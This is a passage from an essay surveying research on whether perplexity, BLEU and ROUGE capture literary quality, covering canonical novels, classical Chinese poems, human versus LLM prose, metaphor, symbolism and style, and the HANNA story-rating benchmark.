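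Canonical and other novels overlap a lot in perplexity. The news-trained model gave canonical novels an average of 82 and the others 65, but the standard deviations were 53 and 75, so one novel's perplexity is poor evidence of whether it is canonical. High perplexity also has various causes. It rose with varied vocabulary, longer sentences and a style heavy in nouns and adjectives, as in Jack Kerouac's *Doctor Sax*. *Nights with Uncle Remus* also scored high, because its dialect spellings are hard for a model to predict whatever their merit. The least perplexing novel in the corpus was *The Graduate*, which begins "Benjamin Braddock graduated from a small eastern college on a day in June." A writer may choose such plain prose as deliberately as James Joyce chose the difficult prose of *Finnegans Wake*, which had the highest perplexity in the corpus.

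Wu and colleagues deliberately left publication date out of their analysis. A model trained on recent text predicts older English less well, so if the canonical novels are older on average, some of the difference may reflect age. Comparing novels within each decade would help settle this.

### Famous works the model already knows

A model's training data can also lower the perplexity of a great work. After "To be, or not to be, that is the", a language model will give "question" a probability close to 1. The line is famous and appears many times in the training data, so its low perplexity is not evidence that Shakespeare wrote predictably.

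Zhao, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Understanding Literary Texts by LLMs*, probably encountered this effect with classical Chinese poetry. They used MOSS, a Chinese language model from Fudan University, to measure the perplexity of poems in a strict form of eight lines with seven characters each. Du Fu and Li Shangyin, two of the most celebrated Tang dynasty poets, had the lowest average perplexities of all the poets tested, at 4.94 and 5.21. An AI poetry program called ShiSanbai scored 5.36, and Zheng Zhen, a much less famous Qing dynasty poet, scored 8.92.

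The researchers' explanation is that MOSS had probably seen Du Fu's and Li Shangyin's poems in training, but they did not test this. Imitation may also play a part, since later poets who borrow from Du Fu make his own phrases look conventional. Either way, the result depends on how quality is measured, even with the same model and the same kind of poem. Poems that experts had labelled as good had a higher average perplexity (8.07) than poems they considered ordinary or poor (7.66), but collections of famous authors had a slightly lower average (7.23) than those of lesser-known poets (7.45).

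Because GPT-2 might have memorised some of the novels, Wu and colleagues trained their own model only on news. Its scores still correlated strongly with GPT-2's. Memorisation would in any case have worked against their finding, by making the canonical novels look more predictable. But the result may not hold for today's much larger models, which are trained on far more text and can memorise more of it. A novel's perplexity always depends on the scoring model's training data. Even among the three small models in this study, the score for *Finnegans Wake* fell from 998 under the news-trained model to 229 under the largest version of GPT-2.

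### Are people less predictable than the machines?

*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) compared human and machine prose using 28 models from six families and two sets of short stories, one from *The New Yorker* and one by skilled writers in workshops. Each model received a story up to a certain point, wrote a continuation exactly as long as the author's next sentence, and then scored both versions.

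For every model and set of stories, the human sentence was less predictable on average than the model's own continuation. Its perplexity was 2.76 to 8.82 times as high, taking the median for each model and set of stories. The ratio was generally higher for *The New Yorker* than for the workshop stories. It also grew after post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, in nine of the eleven models that Sui tested in both versions. For one small Gemma model, scored on *The New Yorker*, it rose from 3.90 to 8.82. The ratio hardly changed for the other two, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B.

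Much of this gap arises because each model scored its own output. Sui checked this by having a separate Llama model score the output of four post-trained models. The human sentences still had higher perplexity, but only by a factor of 1.06 to 1.48. For one OLMo model, the ratio on *The New Yorker* fell from 7.98 to 1.06.

The gap also appears outside literature. In another test with eight post-trained models, the perplexity ratio was 6.6 for amateur stories, 6.0 for student essays and 5.9 for news. Sui therefore relied more on another measure, how much the preceding story helps predict the next sentence. By that measure, the models' writing followed the context more closely than the human writing did, and the difference was larger in fiction.

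The claim that post-training makes models write more predictably is better supported, because Nik Khah and Bahreini tested it without having models score their own stories. They collected 1,389 very short stories from successive training stages of two model families and scored each family's stories with the other family's untuned model. In the Zephyr family, the first stage of post-training reduced average surprisal by about 25%, from 2.105 to 1.581, which lowered perplexity from about 8.2 to 4.9. In the OLMo-2 family, surprisal fell by only 7% to 9%.

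Sui tested whether less predictable prose is better by correlating surprisal with scores from a reward model, a program trained on expert writers' preferences between pairs of passages. The correlation averaged 0.07 for human text and 0.11 for machine text. Less predictable passages scored higher fairly consistently across models, but correlations of this size account for only about 1% of the variation in rank. For human text from *The New Yorker*, the correlation was 0.02. Sui calls the relation strong in the conclusion, but these figures do not support that description. No human readers rated the passages for this test, so the result also depends on the reward model's scores matching the experts' judgments.

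*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compares stories by reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, with stories by models that don't. When an outside model measured perplexity, the reasoning model's story scored higher in all 60 pairs. GPT-5's stories averaged 16.3, for example, while those of DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, averaged 5.1. LLM judges preferred the reasoning models' stories. In Sui's experiment, the reasoning versions were more predictable than the raw models, but each model scored its own text.

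### Why do the results point in different directions?

The studies disagree about whether the better texts are more or less predictable, even when each result is sound on its own terms.

| Texts | Who or what judged quality | Perplexity of the better texts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies, some of them incoherent | Crowdworkers | Lower, except at the extreme | *Trading Off Diversity and Quality* |
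| Published novels | Goodreads averages | Lower | Bizzoni and colleagues |
| Published novels | Syllabuses, anthologies, Nobel Prize | Higher | Bizzoni and colleagues |
| Classical Chinese poems | Experts | Higher | Zhao and colleagues |
| Classical Chinese poems | Fame | Slightly lower | Zhao and colleagues |
| Passages from short stories | Reward model | Slightly higher | Sui |

Part of the disagreement comes from who judges the books. Scholars and prize committees often reward difficulty, while a book needs to please nearly everyone who finishes it to earn a high Goodreads average. The correlation between predictability and judged quality may therefore be positive for one group and negative for the other.

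The relation between perplexity and quality also depends on the range of texts compared. If the sample includes incoherent text, perplexity mainly separates it from coherent text, so lower perplexity appears to mean better writing. Among competent texts, perplexity mainly separates plain or formulaic writing from unusual writing, and the relation can disappear or reverse. Nik Khah and Bahreini encountered both kinds of variation at once when they tried to isolate the effect of predictability. The methods that made Zephyr's stories less predictable also made so many of them incoherent that a clean comparison was impossible.

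Perplexity also depends on the model used to compute it. The score is too low for text that the model generated or memorised, and too high for dialects and periods that were rare in its training data. A researcher who switches scoring models can therefore get a different result from the same stories and judges.

### Is there a best amount of surprise?

Readers may prefer a moderate amount of surprise, which would reconcile some of these findings. In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Berlyne popularised the idea that aesthetic pleasure rises with novelty up to a point and then falls, a pattern known as the Wundt curve. If prose works this way, adding surprise would improve bland machine text but make gibberish worse.

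Sui tested the idea by fitting curves to the reward model's scores. For human text, 34% of the combinations of model and story collection showed a significant peak in quality as average surprisal rose. On average, the peak lay 1.98 standard deviations above the mean. If surprisal is roughly normally distributed, only 2% or 3% of passages lie beyond that point, so there is little evidence that quality declines past the peak. Allowing for a curve also explained less than one additional percentage point of the variation in quality.

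The choice of scale also affects the answer. When perplexity replaced surprisal, the share of combinations with a peak in human text fell from 34% to zero, even though both measures rank the passages identically. A peak that depends on the choice of scale is weak evidence for a general rule about how predictable good prose should be.

Fan fiction offers some evidence against a middle optimum. *Sameness Entices, but Novelty Enchants in Fanfiction Online* (2019) compares the popularity of stories with how unusual their vocabulary and topics are, a broader notion of novelty than perplexity. Conventional stories generally did well, but the number of comments fell and then rose again for the most novel stories. There was a similar rise for unusual topics, though much of it came from a few outliers, including an *I am Groot* story with the most "kudos" (the site's equivalent of likes) ever recorded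 there. The paper suggests that earlier studies may have found a middle optimum because they compared works with different subjects and settings, which is less of a problem among stories about the same characters.

Perplexity is also too crude a measure because it depends only on the average surprisal. Ten words with a surprisal of 3 each have a perplexity of about 20, and so do nine words with a surprisal of 2 each and one with a surprisal of 12. The first passage is mildly unusual throughout, while the second is plain except for one startling word, but they would be equally good under any theory that sets a best level of perplexity.

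Zou and Xu (2026), in *Calibrated Surprise*, replace the middle optimum with two conditions. A good choice should be hard to predict on its own but easy to accept given everything the story has established. In their example, from the film *L.A. Confidential*, a detective in a bar insults a woman he takes for a prostitute who has had surgery to look like a film star, but she is the star. The mistake is startling, yet earlier scenes have prepared for it by introducing a prostitution ring that sells lookalikes and showing that the detective knows nothing about Hollywood.

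To measure this, Zou and Xu score a passage twice, with and without the preceding text, and subtract:

calibrated surprise = average surprisal without context − average surprisal with context

The test used 20 literary passages in Chinese and English, each paired with a version that an experienced writer on the research team had made worse. In one Chinese pair, context lowered the original's surprisal from 4.53 to 3.44 bits per token, a difference of 1.09. It lowered the degraded version's from 5.30 to 5.08, a difference of 0.23. The original had the larger difference in all 20 pairs.

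The individual figures support the theory less well. If good writing is surprising on its own, the originals should have had higher surprisal than their degraded versions without context. Only 10 of the 20 did, although Zou and Xu describe the exceptions as a small number. With context, 14 of the originals had lower surprisal, and therefore lower perplexity, than their degraded versions. So this experiment mostly supports the assumption that better prose is more predictable when a model has read the preceding text.

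Zou and Xu's result also contradicts Sui's. Apart from the units, they calculate the same quantity that Sui used to measure how closely a sentence follows from its context. In Sui's data, a higher value went with slightly lower quality, with correlations of −0.11 for human text and −0.08 for machine text. The difference in materials may explain the conflict. Sui's models failed by continuing a story in the most obvious way, which ties a sentence very closely to its context. Zou and Xu's writer deliberately replaced specific details with stock phrases, which loosened the connection. A sentence can be bad in either way, so neither a high nor a low value reliably indicates quality.

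The 20 out of 20 result is also weaker than it looks. The writer was told to weaken the fit between each passage and its constraints, and the formula measures something close to that fit. Seven of the twelve Chinese pairs come from a single author. Memorisation could also favour the originals, several of which are by popular novelists such as Stephen King. If the book was in the model's training data, the preceding pages would help the model recall the original passage but not the newly written bad one.

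Surprise in a story often comes from the plot rather than the wording. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025) measures surprise in the plots of detective stories. Readers enjoyed the original Sherlock Holmes and Hercule Poirot stories considerably more than the generated ones, but their enjoyment did not correlate significantly with the measured surprise. Their own ratings of surprise did not clearly separate the originals from the generated stories either. Perplexity is even further from measuring this kind of surprise, since a sentence revealing that the narrator is the murderer may use only ordinary words.

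## What do the scores miss in metaphor, symbolism and style?

Metaphor, symbolism and style matter in literature mainly because of their effect on readers, which BLEU, ROUGE and perplexity don't measure. Experiments show some of the consequences, mostly for metaphor. For symbolism and most stylistic devices, the argument is based on how the scores are calculated.

### Four ideas from literary theory

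The Russian critic Viktor Shklovsky argued in 1917 that habit stops people from noticing things and that art restores their attention. A writer makes the familiar strange, so that readers have to look at it for longer. *Foregrounding, Defamiliarization, and Affect* (Miall and Kuiken, 1994) quotes his claim that art exists "to make the stone stony".

In 1932 the Czech theorist Jan Mukařovský described the technique behind this effect, which English-speaking critics call foregrounding. Foregrounded language draws attention to itself by departing from ordinary usage or by repeating a pattern. Foregrounding can involve sound (alliteration), grammar (inverted word order) or meaning (metaphor and irony). Mukařovský noted that conversation and journalism also contain such features, but at random, whereas in literature they form a system. On this definition, foregrounding can raise perplexity, because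 a departure from usage is hard to predict, or lower it, because a repeated pattern becomes easy to predict.

William Empson's *Seven Types of Ambiguity* (1930) traces literary richness to words with several meanings at once. One example is Shakespeare's description of winter branches as "bare ruined choirs, where late the sweet birds sang". Choirs are places for singing, their stalls are wooden, and England had many ruined monasteries. Empson thought the line drew on all these connections together. Wolfgang Iser, a German theorist who wrote on reading in the 1970s, focused on what a text leaves out. A story has gaps, such as an unexplained motive, and readers fill them from what they remember and expect.

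Sui cites Empson and Iser as reasons to measure how uncertain a model is about the next word, but they were writing about uncertainty over what the words already on the page mean. Robert Frost's "Stopping by Woods on a Snowy Evening" ends by repeating the line "And miles to go before I sleep". A model that has just processed the line once can predict the repetition almost perfectly, so the repeated line's surprisal is close to zero. Yet the repetition leads many readers to take "sleep" as death.

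### Do readers respond to foregrounding?

Miall and Kuiken tested Shklovsky's and Mukařovský's ideas in four studies with 198 students at the University of Alberta. The researchers divided three short stories, by Sean O'Faolain, Katherine Mansfield and Virginia Woolf, into 77 to 86 segments each. Three judges listed the foregrounded features of sound, grammar and meaning in every segment. The judges sometimes picked different features but tended to agree on which segments had many, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.58. They discussed their differences and settled on one list, from which the researchers calculated the number of features per syllable in each segment.

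One highly foregrounded segment, from O'Faolain's "The Trout", describes a garden path as "a lofty midnight tunnel of smooth, sinewy branches". The phrase repeats l and s sounds and uses "midnight" and "sinewy" as metaphors. One reader called the passage "very beautiful", and another spoke of "something that's not of this world".

The students first read a story at their normal speed while a computer timed each segment. They then read it again and rated every segment from 1 to 5, some for how striking it was and others for how much feeling it aroused. The table gives the correlations between these measures and the amount of foregrounding in a segment.

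| Story | Readers | Reading time | Strikingness | Feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Trout" (O'Faolain) | 60 English students | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| "The Wrong House" (Mansfield) | 60 English students | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| "The Wrong House" (Mansfield) | 48 psychology students | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| "A Summing Up" (Woolf) | 30 psychology students | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

All twelve correlations are statistically significant. Almost none of the psychology students read literature unless a course required it, so the response does not seem to depend on literary training.

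The correlations are modest, however, and don't prove that the style caused the response. In Mansfield's story, the most foregrounded segments often described the most important events. When the researchers controlled for the number of stressed syllables, the correlations with reading time in the two psychology groups fell to about 0.19 and 0.20, which are not significant on the usual two-sided test. The students also rated how striking the segments were rather than how good they were.

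Foregrounding in sound and meaning slowed readers down in O'Faolain's "The Trout", while foregrounding in grammar slowed them down in Woolf's "A Summing Up". A formula that tracked only one of these features could work for one story and fail for the other.

### Metaphor: can the scores tell invention from error?

Suppose a story contains the unfinished sentence "Her grief was a …". The stock completion is "burden". A more inventive writer might choose "lodger", which suggests that the grief has moved in and has its own habits. A faulty program might produce "went", which is not a noun. The table gives each word an illustrative probability and the corresponding surprisal in bits (base-2 logarithms). It also gives the whole sentence's BLEU and ROUGE-1 scores if the reference text has "burden".

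| Word | Probability | Surprisal | BLEU | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| burden | 0.05 | 4.3 bits | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| lodger | 0.0001 | 13.3 bits | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| went | 0.0001 | 13.3 bits | 0.67 | 0.80 |

None of the scores distinguishes the metaphor from the mistake. If the other four words add up to 20 bits, the sentence has a perplexity of about 29 with "burden" and about 101 with either "lodger" or the mistaken word. BLEU and ROUGE would give credit for "lodger" only if the reference happened to use the same word, and "burden" would then score lower.

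Equal probabilities are an assumption, and a good model would probably rate "went" as less likely. *Shades of Zero* (2025), which compares how people and language models treat improbable and impossible events, starts from the expectation that models reliably give ill-formed continuations lower probabilities. Later context can also separate the two words. "Lodger" makes a next sentence such as "It came down late to breakfast" easier to predict, while "went" does not. Perplexity over a longer passage could therefore capture part of the difference, but only if the writer develops the metaphor.

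Nonsense can also be grammatical. In *A howling success or a working sea?*, Pedinotti, Di Palma and colleagues (2021) contrast "An ambassador is a peacock" with "An ambassador is a fish", which is hard to interpret as a metaphor. They collected 100 metaphors, 47 conventional and 53 creative, and matched each with a literal sentence and a nonsensical one. For "I could almost taste victory", the nonsensical version was "I could almost wash victory". Twenty English speakers rated how meaningful the sentences were on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers also scored the sentences with BERT, a language model that predicts each word from the words on both sides. This score is related to perplexity, but a higher (less negative) value means a more probable sentence.

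| Type of sentence | People's average rating | BERT's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 5.45 | −3.01 |
| Conventional metaphor | 4.86 | −3.62 |
| Creative metaphor | 3.69 | −4.10 |
| Nonsense | 2.70 | −4.96 |

Likelihood therefore partly distinguishes metaphor from nonsense. The gap between creative metaphors and nonsense was statistically significant in BERT's scores, but the smaller gaps higher up the table were not. Griciūtė, Tanti and Donatelli (2022), in *On the Cusp of Comprehensibility*, found the same order with a related model and more sentences.

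Creative metaphors fall between clichés and nonsense in probability. A score that rewards probable sentences will therefore rank clichés above creative metaphors, and one that rewards improbable sentences will rank nonsense above both. Even a target range in the middle would let in some nonsense, because the groups overlap.

Griciūtė and colleagues did better by training a model on labelled examples. It distinguished metaphors from nonsense with 75% accuracy, or 88% on a larger collection. The 75% result probably comes from a test of only about 60 sentences, and the researchers warn that the model may have relied on accidental differences between the metaphors and the nonsense. Still, the results suggest that a language model can contain more information about a metaphor than its likelihood score shows.

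### How have researchers judged generated metaphors?

Some early projects used these scores on figurative language. For *MERMAID*, Chakrabarty, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built a program that turns a literal sentence into a metaphor by replacing its verb. They compared it with three other programs on 150 sentences, using versions by two creative writers as references. Crowdworkers rated the results from 1 to 5.

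A simple word-replacement program got the highest BLEU score, 68.7 out of 100, but its average creativity rating was 2.16. MERMAID scored 66.7 on BLEU and 3.50 for creativity. These are BLEU-2 scores, which are based only on single words and pairs of adjacent words. The BLEU ranking was still partly informative, since the program with the lowest BLEU score also had the lowest creativity rating.

One test sentence shows how this can happen. The literal version was "The wildfire spread through the forest at an amazing speed." One writer replaced "spread" with "ravaged" and the other with "leapt". MERMAID used "danced", which the crowdworkers rated 4.0 for creativity and 3.0 for fluency. The word-replacement program used "saw", which they rated 2.7 and 1.3. Both outputs differ from the writers' versions only in the verb. They share nine of ten words and seven of nine bigrams with those versions,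 so both have a BLEU-2 score of about 0.84 despite their different ratings.

An earlier paper on similes, *Generating similes effortlessly like a Pro* (Chakrabarty, Muresan and Peng, 2020), avoided this problem by scoring only the words after "like a", but the resulting scores were tiny. Two literary experts who had completed the same sentences scored 4.12 out of 100 when one served as the reference for the other, which shows how little the wording of two capable writers overlaps. The program scored 8.03, although crowdworkers rated the experts slightly higher overall (3.54 and 3.44, against 3.32 for the program). The comparison favors the program, because it had two references to match and each expert had one.

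When writers choose the same words, they are likely to choose a stock phrase. For a sentence about a woman drawn to something obscene, the program and one of the experts both wrote "like a moth to a flame". Scoring by overlap with a reference gives that simile full marks and would give a new one almost none.

*Nominal Metaphor Generation with Multitask Learning* (2022) uses perplexity only to measure fluency. It also uses human ratings of fluency, consistency and creativity, on the grounds that automatic metrics are inadequate for metaphor.

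Recent evaluations often rely on human ratings. In *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models* (2026), 70 judges gave 630 generated metaphors an average of 5.99 out of 10. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) separates qualities that a single rating combines. Its evaluators rate a metaphor's novelty and surprise separately from its appropriateness and how well the writer's explanation accounts for it. Although "lodger" and "went" have the same surprisal, "lodger" could score well on both novelty and appropriateness in ratings like these, while "went" would fail on appropriateness.

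Counting figures of speech does not measure how well they are used. *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025) reports similes in all 100 of GPT-4.1's texts and suggests that this overuse may partly explain the model's lower originality score. The researchers had hoped to use language models to label the figures of speech, but Claude and GPT-4o often confused similes with metaphors, so two people labelled them instead.

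Other researchers use automatic scorers designed for creativity. Dinu, Florescu and Resceanu (2025), in *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity of Large Language Models*, gave 24 people and 24 language models eight tasks involving new words and metaphors. An automatic scorer rated the models higher for originality, elaboration and flexibility, but that result depends on the scorer's accuracy. *Automatic Scoring of Metaphor Creativity with Large Language Models* offers some support for this approach. The study collected 4,589 metaphors with human creativity ratings and trained two models on them, and both reliably predicted the ratings of new metaphors. One was GPT-2, which other researchers have used to compute perplexity. It was useful here because it was trained on human judgments, which plain perplexity does not involve.

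### How does a symbol build up over a novel?

Unlike a metaphor, which can succeed within a sentence, a symbol often needs a whole book. At the end of the first chapter of F. Scott Fitzgerald's *The Great Gatsby* (1925), the narrator, Nick, sees Gatsby stretch out his arms towards the dark water. Nick can make out only a green light, which shines on a dock across the bay. The scene does not explain the gesture, which leaves one of Iser's gaps.

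By the fifth chapter, readers know that the dock belongs to Daisy, whom Gatsby loved years earlier. Gatsby mentions the light to her while she stands beside him, and Nick reflects that it has lost its enormous significance and is just a light on a dock again. At the end of the novel, after Gatsby's death, Nick draws on all these earlier mentions when he makes the light an image of the future that people keep reaching for and never catch.

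BLEU cannot connect these scenes because it compares at most four words at a time. If a program reproduced the whole novel but changed "green" to "white" on the last page, it would break the link with Daisy's dock where the symbol matters most. In a novel of about 50,000 words, the change removes one matching word, two bigrams, three trigrams and four 4-grams, so BLEU falls from 1 to about 0.99995. Changing the colour of a minor character's tie would lower BLEU by the same amount. ROUGE-L considers word order across the whole text, but it would also count the change as one missing word.

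Earlier mentions can affect perplexity, but not in a useful way. When the light first appears, little in the text makes the word "green" predictable. By the last chapter the phrase has occurred several times, so "green" is probably easier to predict if the model's input includes the earlier chapters. The word's surprisal would then fall as the light's significance grows. If the model processes the novel in short sections, it scores the phrase without the earlier mentions, as if the light were new.

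Zou and Xu's measure subtracts a passage's surprisal with context from its surprisal without context. It looks more promising because it depends on earlier text, but context makes any repeated detail easier to predict. The green light would raise the score, but so would Gatsby's name and furniture that the narrator mentions twice.

These conclusions about *Gatsby* come from the formulas and from the experimental finding that repetition lowers perplexity, not from a test on the novel. Such a test would have to account for the fact that models may have memorised it.

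### Which stylistic devices do the scores misread?

Deliberate repetition distorts perplexity most directly. Charles Dickens begins the second paragraph of *Bleak House* with "Fog everywhere" and then starts one phrase after another with "fog". Each return of the word lowers perplexity, just as it would if a text generator were stuck in a loop. BLEU can instead penalize repetition because it clips repeated words. If an output uses "fog" ten times and the reference uses it once, nine of the ten count as errors, even if the repetition is a deliberate refrain.

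Sentence fragments can lower a BLEU score through the brevity penalty. *Bleak House* opens with a one-word sentence, "London.", followed by several more without a main verb. If a writer uses fragments like these to cut a 100-word description to 60 words, and the longer version is the reference, the penalty multiplies the score by e^(1 − 100/60), or about 0.51. The shorter version loses almost half its score even if all its words appear in the reference. Perplexity may also rise, because a full stop after a single word is unusual, though a model can adjust after a few such sentences.

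Dialect affects all three scores, since they depend on exact spellings. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn says "but that ain't no matter" when he introduces himself. Against a reference of "but that doesn't matter", this phrase scores 0.75 on ROUGE-1 but 0 on BLEU, because the two share no run of three words. Dialect also raises perplexity, as it did for *Nights with Uncle Remus*.

Trained readers may value fragments and slang. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), three expert readers compared two imitations of the novelist Junot Díaz, one by a human writer and one by a language model trained on Díaz's work. All three found the model's version closer to Díaz's style. One praised its fragments and phrases such as "las plagas", and found the human version more restrained and formal. A score that treats fragments and slang as faults would have penalised what that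 reader liked. This is a single example, and it concerns fidelity to one author's style.

A very small change in wording can remove irony. In "A Summing Up", Woolf's heroine is glad to be with Bertram, "who could be trusted, even out of doors, to talk without stopping", which is both praise and complaint. If a program wrote "who could be trusted, even out of doors, to listen without complaining", the irony would be gone and Bertram would become a considerate companion, yet BLEU would still be about 0.73 and ROUGE-1 would be 0.83. Perplexity might reflect this irony, because "talk" is a slightly unexpected word after "trusted". It would be less useful for a conventional compliment to a character whom earlier chapters have shown to be a fool, because that irony depends entirely on what the reader knows.

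Free indirect discourse gives a character's thoughts in the narrator's third person, without a label such as "she thought". If a man has plainly left for good and the next sentence is "Of course he would come back tomorrow", readers understand that this is the abandoned woman's hope, not a fact, and briefly share it. Adding "She thought that" to the sentence removes the effect by explaining it.

If the explained version is the reference, every n-gram in the shorter sentence matches, and its BLEU score drops to 0.65 only because it is three words short. If the shorter version is the reference, the explained one scores 0.64. Both scores reflect the number of words added or removed, not the change in whose belief the sentence expresses. Perplexity can change when a character's voice brings different vocabulary into the narration, but it does not identify the speaker.

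### Does surprisal track some of these effects?

One argument for perplexity is that surprisal, the quantity it averages, may capture part of what Shklovsky meant by making perception last longer. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (Momen, Sitter and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found people read high-surprisal words more slowly. Miall and Kuiken's readers also slowed down at foregrounded segments, but neither study measured surprisal and foregrounding in the same stories.

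Momen and colleagues tested the idea on metaphor, using 15,155 metaphorical words from fiction, news, academic prose and conversation. One example is "arrested" in "The arrested water shone and danced", from A. S. Byatt's novel *Still Life*. Crowdworkers had chosen the most and least novel metaphors from groups of four. The researchers correlated the resulting novelty scores with each word's surprisal under 16 language models.

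The best correlation between surprisal and novelty was 0.42, rising to 0.50 when the model could also use the rest of the sentence. Surprisal accounts for at most about a quarter of the variation in novelty. Larger models did worse on this material. The correlation fell from 0.42 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.32 for a much larger Qwen model, so predicting text better did not make surprisal a better measure of novelty.

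A follow-up study, *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (Momen and Zarrieß, 2026), gives a likely reason. It compared surprisal with word frequency, meaning how common a word is in the language as a whole. Rarity alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the novelty ratings, higher than surprisal from any of the models tested. The researchers also followed one small model through its training. Its surprisal matched the novelty ratings best very early on, with a rank correlation of 0.62, which fell to 0.45 after further training. At that early stage, its surprisal also closely followed word frequency, with a correlation of 0.89, or 0.95 when the researchers counted frequency in the model's own training data.

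Surprisal may therefore appear to detect metaphor largely because it is sensitive to rare words. Word frequency alone cannot identify a metaphor, because "arrested" is equally common in the language whether a sentence applies it figuratively to water or literally to a burglar.

Some contextual signal remains when word frequency is held constant. Momen and colleagues also used a set of 104 words that two linguists had placed in both a conventional and a novel metaphor. A randomly chosen novel metaphor from this set has higher surprisal than a randomly chosen conventional one 64% to 75% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance. Larger models did better on this set. So the reply is partly right, but the effect is much too weak to judge an individual metaphor.

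Even a perfect measure of novelty would not measure literary merit. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) finds that expert writers did not see creativity in about 91% of the expressions with the most unusual n-grams. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a similar mismatch in whole short stories, with little strong agreement between seven automatic measures and human ratings on eleven dimensions.

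## How well do the scores agree with readers of generated stories?

BLEU and ROUGE agree weakly or not at all with readers' ratings of individual stories. Perplexity does somewhat better, mainly because readers dislike incoherent text. BLEU and ROUGE look much more reliable when researchers compare the average ratings of whole systems, but part of that improvement comes from the averaging itself.

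### The HANNA benchmark

The most direct test of BLEU and ROUGE on fiction uses HANNA, a collection of rated stories that Chhun, Colombo and colleagues published with *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (2022). The collection covers 96 prompts from WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories on request. Each prompt has one human story and one from each of ten systems, for 1,056 stories in total. Three of the systems were storytelling programs, and the other seven were general language models that the researchers had trained further on the forum's stories. The best of them was a version of GPT-2, so the results describe machine fiction as it was several years ago.

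Three crowdworkers rated each story from 1 to 5 on six criteria: relevance to the prompt, coherence, empathy (how well the reader understood the characters' emotions), surprise at the ending, engagement and complexity. Across all six, the human stories averaged 3.76, the best system 2.73 and the worst 1.86. Chhun and colleagues then computed 72 automatic metrics, many of them variants of one another, using the human story for each prompt as the reference text. They excluded the human stories from the correlations because a group of outliers can inflate them.

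One prompt imagines an afterlife in which people fight every animal they ever killed, and the main character used to be an exterminator. In the human story he has been fighting raccoons, skunks and opossums with his bare hands for 3,000 years. One system wrote a rambling monologue about what kind of people become exterminators. Another system's story began "It was hell" and a few sentences later treated hell as a young man lying on his floor. The raters preferred this story, giving it an average of 3.2 over the six criteria, compared with 2.2 for the monologue. Both had a BLEU score of 0.01, but their ROUGE-1 scores matched the raters' ranking, with 0.33 for the hell story and 0.24 for the monologue.

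The human story scores a perfect 1.00 on both BLEU and ROUGE-1 because it is its own reference. Its raters gave it an average of 3.0, slightly below the second generated story's average. They also disagreed about it a good deal, with one giving it 1 for complexity and another giving it 4.

To measure agreement on individual stories, Chhun and colleagues worked prompt by prompt. For each prompt they correlated the ten generated stories' scores with their ratings, and then they averaged the 96 results:

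story-level correlation = (1/96) × Σ r(scores of the ten stories for prompt i, their ratings)

Most metrics correlated moderately (0.3 to 0.5) or weakly (below 0.3) with the human criteria. BLEU was not among the five best metrics for any criterion. ROUGE-1 did better, with a Pearson correlation of 0.31 for surprise and 0.55 for complexity. Metrics that did well on one criterion also tended to do well on the others, which suggests that they were measuring some general difference between better and worse stories rather than specific qualities such as empathy or surprise.

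### Why do averages agree so much better?

Chhun and colleagues calculated system-level correlations by averaging each system's scores and ratings over all 96 prompts, then correlating the ten pairs of averages. These correlations were much higher. The Pearson correlation was 0.80 between BLEU and relevance, and 0.93 between ROUGE-1 and complexity.

Averaging can produce a rise like this even if a score cannot tell a system's good stories from its bad ones. Suppose that the systems' true quality varies with a standard deviation of 0.25, which is about the spread of the ten average ratings in HANNA. Suppose also that each story's rating differs from its system's average with a standard deviation of 0.75, and that the automatic score varies just as much but independently of the rating. The score and the rating then share only the difference between systems, so over individual stories

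r = 0.25² / (0.25² + 0.75²) = 0.10

Averaging over 96 stories divides the variance of the individual deviations by 96, from 0.5625 to about 0.006, and leaves the difference between systems untouched:

r = 0.25² / (0.25² + 0.006) ≈ 0.91

A correlation of 0.91 would let a developer rank the ten systems fairly well.

The high correlations also depend on which systems are compared. When Chhun and colleagues removed the weakest systems one at a time, the correlations for four of the six criteria fell considerably and recovered only when few systems were left. Correlations based on four or five data points are so erratic that the recovery may mean little. Developers today usually want to compare strong systems, which is the harder case. Some metrics with very high system-level correlations, such as DepthScore, also did badly on the more practical question of which of two systems was reliably better.

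Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel (2024) reanalyzed the same ratings with a stricter method in *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?*. They pooled all the stories before computing the correlation, arguing that correlating prompt by prompt suits translation, where different outputs for one sentence should look alike, but not stories. Pooling tends to lower the correlation for a metric like ROUGE, whose values vary between prompts with the length and wording of the reference. With pooling, the older metrics had average Kendall correlations of at most 0.18, which corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.28 for normally distributed data. When scores were averaged by system, the correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.57. A single human rater's system averages had a correlation of 0.73 with those of all three raters, though this figure is slightly inflated because the group average includes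 that rater's own ratings.

### Does ROUGE recognise complexity, or only length?

ROUGE-1's correlation of 0.55 with complexity is the best story-level result for either of the two original scores. This version of ROUGE-1 measures recall, which depends on the story's length. If the reference has 400 words, a story of 100 words can match at most 100 of them, so its ROUGE-1 cannot exceed 0.25. A story of 400 words will match many of the reference's function words whatever it is about.

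Longer stories also have more room for what HANNA's raters counted as complexity. Raters were instructed to give the top rating only to stories with at least three of five features: complex concepts, realistic characters, an intricate plot, an underlying history and precise descriptions.

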